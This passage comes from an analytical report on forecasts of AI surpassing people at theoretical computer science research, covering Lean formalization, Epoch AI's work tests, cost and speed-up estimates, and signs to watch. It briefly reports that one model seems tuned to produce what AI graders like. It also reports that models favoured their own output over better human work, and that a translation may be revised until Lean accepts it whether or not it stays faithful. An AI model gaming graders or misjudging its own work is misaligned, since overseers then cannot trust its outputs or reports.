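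The same thing can happen in a long project because the AI keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. A revision counts as a success whether it preserves the argument, repairs a mistake or replaces the argument. In OpenAI's written proof, one estimate controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest result in Lean needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean file use different arguments to bound the effect of pressure. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

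They also argue that faithful translation cannot be fully automated. A text can define a number as the smallest n for which a certain polynomial equation has no whole-number solution. If the equation has a solution for every n, no such number exists, and an honest translator should refuse to continue. No algorithm can always tell when this happens, even with an oracle for the halting problem. But this limit also applies to human translators, and it concerns all possible texts, so it does not show that AI will remain worse than people at translating the papers researchers actually publish.

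Gasarch is fairly relaxed about this. He writes that Lean has a good track record, though these proofs are uncharted territory, and that people will get better at stating theorems in Lean. AI can evidently also find some of these errors when somebody tells it where to look. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to each of the two Navier–Stokes passages and asked about discrepancies, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes.

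How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can skip the written proof and check just the formal statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually a tiny part of the formalization, which can be very long. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Lean is much less help to someone who wants to learn the method from the paper. For now, people should still check the statement, though few would mind handing over this tedious work if AI became reliable enough to do it.

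### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tests several of these abilities together by giving models the work its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

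Epoch tested newer models the following month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to train research taste using AI judges.

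Epoch's work is closer to economics and data analysis than to theory, and a small set of tasks from one employer can't represent all research. But choosing which of many results matter is similar to what theorists now have to do with hundreds of AI proofs.

### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

AI does much better on tasks whose answers a computer can check than on open-ended ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers. No result on open-ended work comes close. Similarly, the commentator Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like.

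It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade, and that forecasts based on them increasingly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in practice. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. On the other side, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports on the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. Professionals judge whether the AI's work is as good as the freelancer's. The best model succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November 2026.

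| Test | AI's task | AI's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (OpenAI) | Answer research-level problems | 98% right | An answer key |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 (Hong) | Do Epoch's own work | 82% for the best model | No task at the employee standard |
| Choice of proposals (Baig and colleagues) | Pick the better of two | 60% agreement with experts | 77% between experts |
| New proposals (Zhong and colleagues) | Propose a project | 50 out of 100 for expected success | 71 for human papers |
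| Remote Labor Index (Welingelichte Kringen) | Complete a freelance project | 41.3% acceptable | The freelancer's own work |

These scores are not on a common scale. A test can hardly measure further progress once a model scores 98% on it, so the gap between the scores would seem to shrink even if AI's real lead in mathematics kept growing. The rise in freelance scores does show that AI can improve quickly on tasks that only people can grade. But a freelance client has already decided what they want, so the test does not measure whether AI can choose a worthwhile project.

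### Work that people may want to keep

Many mathematicians who expect AI to become better at everything still don't think mathematics would be finished. They told Understanding AI that solving open problems is only one goal of mathematics, and that AI doesn't change why people might want to do mathematics. A declaration by 25 Fields medallists in September 2026, quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, describes problem-solving as a tool and a proxy for the real aim of understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), three mathematicians discuss what they value about doing mathematics, a question that seemed less urgent when only people could do it.

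If the aim is for people to understand why a theorem is true, they have to do some of the work themselves. Even if AI writes the best possible explanation of the Unique Games proof, Moshkovitz still has to read it and think it through to understand it. By contrast, people compare a Lean statement with the one in a paper because AI is unreliable at it, and they would have little reason to continue if AI did it better.

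People might keep some role in choosing questions and making definitions even if AI could do both. A person may want to pursue a question out of curiosity even if AI would have chosen a more productive one. A definition of privacy or fairness has to match what people care about, so they may insist on approving it even if AI writes every draft. But approving a definition takes much less work than inventing one, so it might employ far fewer researchers.

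## When do researchers expect AI to surpass people, and how good were earlier forecasts?

Several prominent researchers expect AI to surpass people at most theoretical computer science research within a few years, while others expect people to keep setting its direction. Earlier forecasts are a reason for caution about both views. Forecasts about proofs were mostly far too conservative, and forecasts about automating broader work have been too conservative in some cases and too optimistic in others.

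### Earlier forecasts

Gasarch has listed his forecasts for when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was much too early. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right, though he probably did not expect an AI to prove it. In January 2026 he thought a proof would take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI released one that October.

Fortnow made a broader forecast in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* in January 2025. He correctly expected that AI would soon check well-written proofs by translating them into Lean. But he thought the best mathematicians would do fine, because they could find proofs that AI could not. At the time AI had played only minor roles in developing new ideas for theorems, but less than two years later it had proved VP ≠ VNP.

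In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged AI to be at about the level of a contest problem. He was not making a forecast, but Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, considered the assessment obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane. After OpenAI's ten results in August, Alberto wrote as if a later model would prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2027, but Claude proved it in November 2026.

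AI specialists' forecasts were no better than mathematicians'. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred machine-learning researchers when AI would routinely choose and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. The median answer was around 2060. AI reached that level at proving theorems more than 30 years earlier than that, though it has not shown that it can choose them.

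One reason for these errors is that people judged AI by the models they could use. Yuen got little help from GPT-5.5 on quantum games a month before OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the theorem. Progress was also abrupt. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when one upgrade started to produce major results. Extrapolating from the earlier attempts would not have predicted this. (The record may also look worse than it was, since people are more likely to write about a forecast that failed badly.)

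Forecasts of AI's performance on messier work have often been too optimistic. The research organization METR charts the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to Naam, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, had AI taking over coding and then its own development in 2027. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that at the end of 2025 the group pushed these milestones about three years later. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved up the date when it expects a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.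 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly in August. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) changed them much more three months later.

### What researchers expect now

These forecasts and opinions all date from 2026, but they do not all concern the same work.

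| Who | Month | Expectation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimerman | July | AI will "very shortly" be superhuman | Everything professional mathematicians currently do |
| Aaronson | August | The last year of research "in the style we've known it" | How people do mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| Impagliazzo | October | AI does most of the solving, and perhaps the rest from next year | Proof first, then checking and explaining |
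| Paturi | October | People will go on shaping the frontier | The direction of research |
| Williams | October | A major revolution, in a field still worth entering | The whole field, with no date |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | Research on AI itself |

Tsimerman argues that people keep naming things AI will never do, and AI then does them. Aaronson was reacting to the August results, and his phrase "the style we've known it" is a weaker claim than it may sound, because research could change completely within a year while people still contributed to it. In the same post he wrote that AI might make human-led mathematical research pointless by the time the 11- and 12-year-olds he teaches at a summer camp are adults, which is several years away.

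After AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams spoke to the news agency AFP in an interview that The Standard published. Impagliazzo's remark about next year was closer to an admission of uncertainty than a forecast, since he added that he had no idea what research would be like by then. Paturi thinks shaping the frontier is within human capacity and creativity, and would tell students to learn the tools while developing their own judgment. He may be right that people can shape the frontier, but AI could still be better at it.

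Alberto quotes Terence Tao asking that July what happens if AI produces a long proof that nobody understands, including the people who prompted it. AI could cause that problem even if it surpassed people only at proving theorems.

The AI Futures Project gives the most exact forecast. It defines a *superhuman AI researcher* roughly as AI that an AI company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This compares AI alone with people alone, so AI could meet the definition without reaching the team threshold, because people might still improve on what it does by itself. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Those tasks would include nearly all of theoretical computer science, even choosing questions and making definitions.

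Lifland and colleagues reached 2027 by several methods:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

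The agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the methods draw heavily on data from a single company. The full model's early date also depends on a doubtful starting point. In its median run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. Tests of research taste so far give little support for this, since models barely beat chance at picking the better proposal and tended to reuse existing ideas.

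In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The argument from trends

Many expectations of this kind rely on some version of the following argument:

1. AI's capabilities are rising quickly.
2. Proof provides a clear training signal, so theoretical computer science benefits early.
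3. The cost of AI's work is falling.
4. AI speeds up its own development, so progress will continue or accelerate.
5. Therefore AI will soon do the research better and more cheaply than people.

The claim about training signals is the best supported, but it holds for proofs and not for definitions or the choice of questions. The other three premises need more evidence.

### Are capabilities rising faster?

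OpenAI's post included a measure of how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning. The measure, *log-perplexity* or *pretraining loss*, is

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, and the model that began solving major mathematical problems scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

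Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months.

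But the recent rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and extra computing all at once. This would bend the curve sharply without any help from AI. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though it says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Toby Ord has suggested that the bend might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of test data.

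Pretraining loss is also an incomplete guide to mathematical ability. It barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet over that time OpenAI's models became able to solve five of six Olympiad problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. A slower fall in the loss would therefore not mean that progress on proofs had slowed.

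Epoch AI found that the capabilities of finished models also began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. One of its four measures showed no change, perhaps because that test allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Capabilities are clearly rising fast where developers can train for them, which makes this premise stronger for proofs than for research as a whole.

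### Are costs falling?

Simple cost comparisons favour AI in mathematics. In First Proof's October round, OpenAI's plain model spent about $5 for each correct answer. But the hardest problems can still be very expensive. Gasarch cites reports that OpenAI spent around $15 million on the Navier–Stokes problem. That would pay a researcher $150,000 a year for a century, so the AI attempt isn't obviously cheaper than a human one, although nobody knows whether a century of human work would have been enough.

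Gasarch also asks whether theorem provers will develop as chess programs did. In 1997, ordinary people could not buy a computer as strong as Deep Blue, but now they can download a free program that beats the world champion.

AI compares less favourably with people in AI research itself. METR's *expenditure horizon* is the budget above which people would achieve more improvement than an AI system for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then tried to improve on an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 each. Their estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%.

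Developers have since released stronger models, and theory does not require expensive experiments, so these horizons are probably too low for proving theorems today. But they show that AI can pass the cost threshold for small improvements well before it does for large ones.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this,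 and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had also not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times.

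The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that the index measures easily checked tasks, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase.

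Anthropic's speedup may instead be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it had introduced reasoning models but AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed about a year later. If both speedups had the same cause, the 1.9 is real but is weak evidence that AI is improving itself. Another doubling at Anthropic would be hard to explain this way.

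Employees report much larger effects. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at around 12 times, but METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa applied standard economic models, which implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code was of the same quality. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Controlled trials have also become difficult. METR (2026) found in February that one of its experiments no longer produced reliable results, largely because many developers refused to work without AI.

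Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI speeds up its own progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed between the two statements, or they may reflect different standards. Either way, they are poor evidence for a precise forecast.

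AI is probably speeding up its own development, but nobody outside the AI companies can establish by how much. The argument that AI will surpass people depends on this speedup less for proofs, where AI is already settling famous problems, than for the rest of research. There, self-improvement would have to make AI better at choosing questions and making definitions, and the benchmarks that show the speedup hardly test either skill.

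### Could institutions set the date instead?

In February 2026, the blog 4gravitons responded to a claim by Kaplan, who trained as a theoretical physicist before co-founding Anthropic, that AI could be writing papers as good as those of the top physicists in about three years. The post argues that even if the claim is true, it doesn't settle when AI would replace physicists, because adoption would be uneven. Some subfields would embrace AI while others banned it, and wealthy outsiders who paid for AI research would choose only topics they had heard of.

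This is persuasive about physicists' jobs, but less so about who produces the best results, since OpenAI could release 722 manuscripts without waiting for universities to change their hiring rules. The point about topics does carry over, because AI companies have concentrated on problems that people had already stated, often famous ones. An obscure area could be left to people for years because nobody had paid to run a strong model on it. Companies could also lose interest in theory. Gasarch is surprised that they work on it at all, since mathematicians with open problems are a small market.

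Companies and governments might also deliberately slow AI development, but the AI Futures Project assumes in its dates that they won't do so substantially. In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Pachocki has since proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

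A slowdown of this kind would affect proofs less than the rest of research. Companies could keep running the models that settled this year's conjectures, but choosing questions and making definitions better than people do would probably require a model that nobody has yet trained.

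## What signs would show that point approaching?

Seven signs would help show how close AI is to doing all the useful research in theoretical computer science. They relate to different thresholds: AI does every task better than people (task), people add nothing to what AI produces alone (team), or people cost more than their contribution is worth (cost).

| Sign | What would show AI near or past the threshold | Threshold |
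|---|---|---|
| Share of a fixed problem list that AI solves alone | It rises towards 100% | Task, for proofs |
| Effect of adding an expert | A controlled trial finds no improvement | Team |
| Expert hours per result | They fall almost to zero, including checking | Cost and team |
| Cost per result | AI is cheaper at every level of difficulty | Cost |
| AI-posed questions and definitions | Other researchers build on them as often as on human ones | Task, for questions and definitions |
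| Blind comparison of papers | Experts rate AI papers at least as highly as human ones | Task, for whole papers |
| Problems on which AI keeps failing | People no longer solve any that AI has failed on | Task |

The measurements so far mostly concern proofs and their cost.

### Problems chosen in advance

Announcements are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds, because companies choose what to announce. A fairer method is to fix a list of open problems, give every model the same budget and report all the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) did this in *FrontierMath Erdős* with 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, picked them from the 652 still open in August 2026. Any solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

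Each model got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. The models had an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers but no internet access. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, or 3%, and four other models settled none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled three more.

One of those three dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. If a set of n numbers is built by doubling from 1 like this, its largest number is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

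By 29 October, the running list in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) included solutions to 17 of the 68 problems (25%), many of them from OpenAI's October release. This figure isn't comparable with Astra's 3% because it counts solutions by anyone, human or AI, on any budget.

The score can be too low or too high. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, which makes the score too low. The score can be too high because the conjectures are not fully independent. Seven concern *Sidon sets*, in which no two pairs of members have the same sum, so one new idea might settle several. Three others are versions of a single question about colouring the plane. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and proving any one of these would settle all three conjectures. The training data of later models may also include the published solutions.

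AI's share of new solutions is a worse measure than its score on a fixed list of problems, because the share also depends on whether people are still trying to solve them. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped working on them once AI began to solve them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). If other experts do the same, AI's share will rise even if AI does not improve.

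Erdős's problems are mostly in number theory and combinatorics, so they are only a rough guide to theoretical computer science. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library, which supplied 50 of the 68 Lean statements, has more than 1,000 open conjectures, but its contents depend on what contributors chose to formalize. Complexity theory is harder to cover because it is awkward to formalize.

Conference papers are another possible source of test problems. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026* (siddevic, 2026), a recent PhD graduate describes an e-mail from an 18-year-old who claimed to have solved a problem that the graduate and co-authors had posed in 2024 at COLT, a learning theory conference. GPT-5.6 could apparently solve it from a single prompt. Someone could compile a fixed list of such problems from several years and test every new model on it.

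### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a 9% success rate

OpenAI's October release looks like a much larger test, with 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, or about 9%. The actual rate at which AI can solve open problems could be higher or lower than that.

One reason is that a family of results doesn't always correspond to one solved problem. Some families contain only partial progress, which makes 9% too high, but one family might settle several problems on the list, which would make it too low. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved lesser problems that nobody has counted. As an invented example, if a quarter of the families are partial and each of the other 279 settles one problem, the success rate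 is 7%. If the model also solved 200 problems that OpenAI left out, the rate is 12%.

The model also used little compute on most problems, and would probably have solved more of them with more compute. On Bloom's list, more compute and repeated attempts raised the number of problems Astra solved from two to five.

OpenAI also selected the 4,000 problems. The model would do worse on open problems in general if OpenAI favoured areas that suit AI, but it might do better on ordinary ones if OpenAI favoured famous problems that many people had failed to solve.

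AI could pass the task threshold for proofs while still failing on most of the problems it attempts. No mathematician could settle 9% of 4,000 open problems in a lifetime, so the 9% figure, even if accurate, would not show that people are better at proofs.

### Does an expert still help?

The best test of the team threshold would be a randomized trial. Researchers would let AI work alone on a randomly chosen half of a set of problems and pair it with an expert on the other half. Both halves would need the same model and amount of computing, since an expert who redirects a model several times also gives it several more attempts. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the trial would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's experiment.

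The trial would have to be large. If AI alone solved 50% of the problems and the pairs solved 60%, the researchers would need nearly 400 problems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. First Proof has ten problems in each round, and the experiment with expert hints for the Pharos harness used only one problem. A large trial might also take so long that newer models would make its results out of date before it ended.

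It is hard to tell afterwards how much the expert contributed. Epoch AI has a separate list of about 50 problems whose solutions a special-purpose program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) describes how researchers working with AI solved one of them, about whether polynomials with rational coefficients can have a certain kind of symmetry. One of the researchers said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI counted this as a human solution in August 2026 because it credited AI only when AI had clearly supplied the core ideas.

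In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve alone. The label is more accurate, but it doesn't show that the people were necessary, since AI might have solved the problem alone with more computing power.

A trial that only counted solved problems would also miss some of what people add. Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active contributors to Bloom's website, told Quanta Magazine that AI is clearly better at mathematics than he is, but that the proofs he ends up writing are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. So the trial should also have experts grade the final papers.

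### Expert hours and disclosure

Expert hours per result should include the time specialists spend choosing the problem, steering the AI, checking the proof and writing it up. Papers rarely report these hours, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures.

One sign would be a rise in the number of theorems, since experts would probably publish more if each took much less of their time. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no evidence by June 2026 that papers on arXiv, the main preprint server, contained more theorems and lemmas than before. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more authors. These figures predate the major results of August and October, and people may use the time they save for something other than proving more theorems.

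Later counts will be harder to interpret. The Insider (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each author to two submissions a month, so output per author may now fall even if the research takes no longer than before.

Disclosure of AI use is another indirect measure. According to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), the share of arXiv mathematics preprints that mention using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

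Part of this rise may come from authors being more open about using AI. *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a Peking University study in which only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed the use of AI writing tools. That was about one in 40 of the papers the researchers suspected of using them. The study covers writing across science rather than proofs, but it shows how far disclosure can fall short of actual use.

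Figures for mathematics also miss much of theoretical computer science, because theorists usually post papers in arXiv's computer science categories or on ECCC, a server for complexity theory, and their main conferences are STOC and FOCS. Counting AI statements in those places would be more relevant and need not take long. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened every new submission in two arXiv mathematics categories for five days and recorded their statements about AI.

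Expert hours can also fall because nobody is checking the work. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. This saves the authors time, but anyone who wants to use the result has to check it. The count of expert hours should therefore include readers' time, such as the time specialists are now spending on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

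### Cost per result

The cost of a result should include the failed attempts, because leaving them out can make the same project look far cheaper. Astra's two successes in the $300 test on Bloom's list cost $218 and $247. But 68 attempts at $300 each come to about $20,000, so Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. Across all the attempts, including repeats and larger budgets, five solutions cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each, though the cheapest single success cost $47.

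At a salary of $150,000 a year, $10,000 pays for about three and a half weeks of a researcher's time, and few researchers would expect to settle one of these conjectures that quickly. So AI is already much cheaper on the problems it can solve. The average can't be used to estimate the cost of solving the rest, because nobody knows whether spending more on the same model would ever solve them.

Prices can also be misleading. OpenAI had not announced a price for Astra when Epoch AI ran the test, and the actual price was about twice what Epoch AI had assumed, which the researchers later corrected for. A developer can charge less than it spends on computing, which makes AI look cheaper than it is. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, for the October release, OpenAI gave the average computing per result but not the figures for individual problems,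 so outsiders can't tell how much the most important results cost.

### AI-posed questions and definitions

Researchers could keep a register of questions and definitions that AI systems stated first. After two or three years, they could count how many had led to work by other people, and do the same for human questions and definitions from the same period to compare.

Neither First Proof nor Bloom's list measures the ability to find problems. Adamczewski and Bloom say their list tests only the ability to solve them, and add that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems.

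There is some evidence that people take up AI's *techniques*. OpenAI's May disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane relied on algebraic number theory, and Quanta Magazine reports that people used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, later applied such techniques to the sum-product conjecture, which says that adding or multiplying pairs of numbers from a set must produce many different results. They found sets of real numbers that have both fewer sums and fewer products than expected. People can thus learn something useful from an AI proof, but in these cases they applied it to questions that people had posed.

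A count of follow-up work could be misleading too. AI systems might write many of the later papers, and a company might pay for work on its own model's questions. A good question could also go unnoticed among thousands of others, or a researcher might publish it without saying that AI suggested it.

### Blind comparison of papers

To compare finished papers fairly, experts would rate human and AI papers on similar topics without knowing who wrote them. They would judge whether each paper is correct, original, important and clear.

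First Proof did part of this in June, when its referees assessed novelty and exposition as well as correctness. But they judged the AI answers against the standard for publication, not against human papers. Zhong and colleagues' reviewers compared AI work with human work blind, but the AI work consisted of proposals in other areas of computing.

Praise from an expert who knows that AI wrote a paper is weaker evidence. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended accepting the May disproof without hesitation if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, but OpenAI had chosen which result to show.

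The choice of papers can also make a blind test unfair. Published human papers have already passed peer review, so comparing them with a random sample of AI papers would favour people, while comparing a company's ten best AI papers with ordinary human ones would favour AI. Even without being told, referees may recognize AI papers by their style.

### Problems on which AI keeps failing

If AI repeatedly failed on one kind of problem while people kept solving problems of that kind, that would show where people were still needed. Repeated failure by one model is much weaker evidence. When Adamczewski and Bloom published their results, Astra had not solved 63 of the 68 conjectures. It had made 172 complete attempts at 56 of those 63, with two to five attempts at each. By the end of October, 12 of the 63 had solutions.

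Earlier patterns of failure did not last either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reported in January that AI succeeded in only 1–2% of attempts at Erdős problems, with most successes on easier ones. Terence Tao thought at the time that even moderately difficult problems might remain out of reach.

AI can also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Lean's library may lack a theorem that the proof needs, or the problem may have no solution of the required kind. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems on its program-checked list ask for an object that doesn't exist.

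The most useful number to track would be how many problems people solve after a strong AI system has failed on them with a generous budget. First Proof's October round produced no examples, because each of its ten problems was solved by at least one AI system, but all ten had short proofs. Keeping this count requires a public record of failures, and in June 2026 Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts at its list of problems whose solutions are checked by a program.

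Two problems to watch in theoretical computer science are proving strong lower bounds for general circuits and explaining why satisfiability programs work so well in industry. People have also made little progress on the lower bounds, so AI's failures there are weak evidence about who is better. If people explained the success of satisfiability programs after AI had tried and failed, that would be strong evidence of a human advantage.

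### What would a proof of P ≠ NP show?

A proof of P ≠ NP by AI would be strong evidence that AI can find new proof techniques, since the known barriers rule out many familiar ones. But it would be weak evidence that AI can do the rest of research, because people posed the question and wrote the definitions more than 50 years ago. The proof might also have cost millions of dollars or depended on an expert's suggestions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's famous results an existence proof, meaning that they show AI can make a major contribution but leave other questions open.

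An example with invented numbers shows how little such a proof should change anyone's mind about research as a whole. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is about to surpass people at every research task, and an 80% chance that it will surpass them only at proofs. They expect AI to prove P ≠ NP within a few years with probability 30% in the first case and 20% in the second. If AI does prove it, the chance that AI is about to surpass people at everything becomes

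(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 27%

If researchers instead widely adopted a definition that AI invented, and this were ten times as likely in the first case as in the second, the same calculation would raise the 20% to about 71%. Such a definition would attract far less attention than a proof of P ≠ NP, but it would be better evidence of whether people will keep any part of the research.

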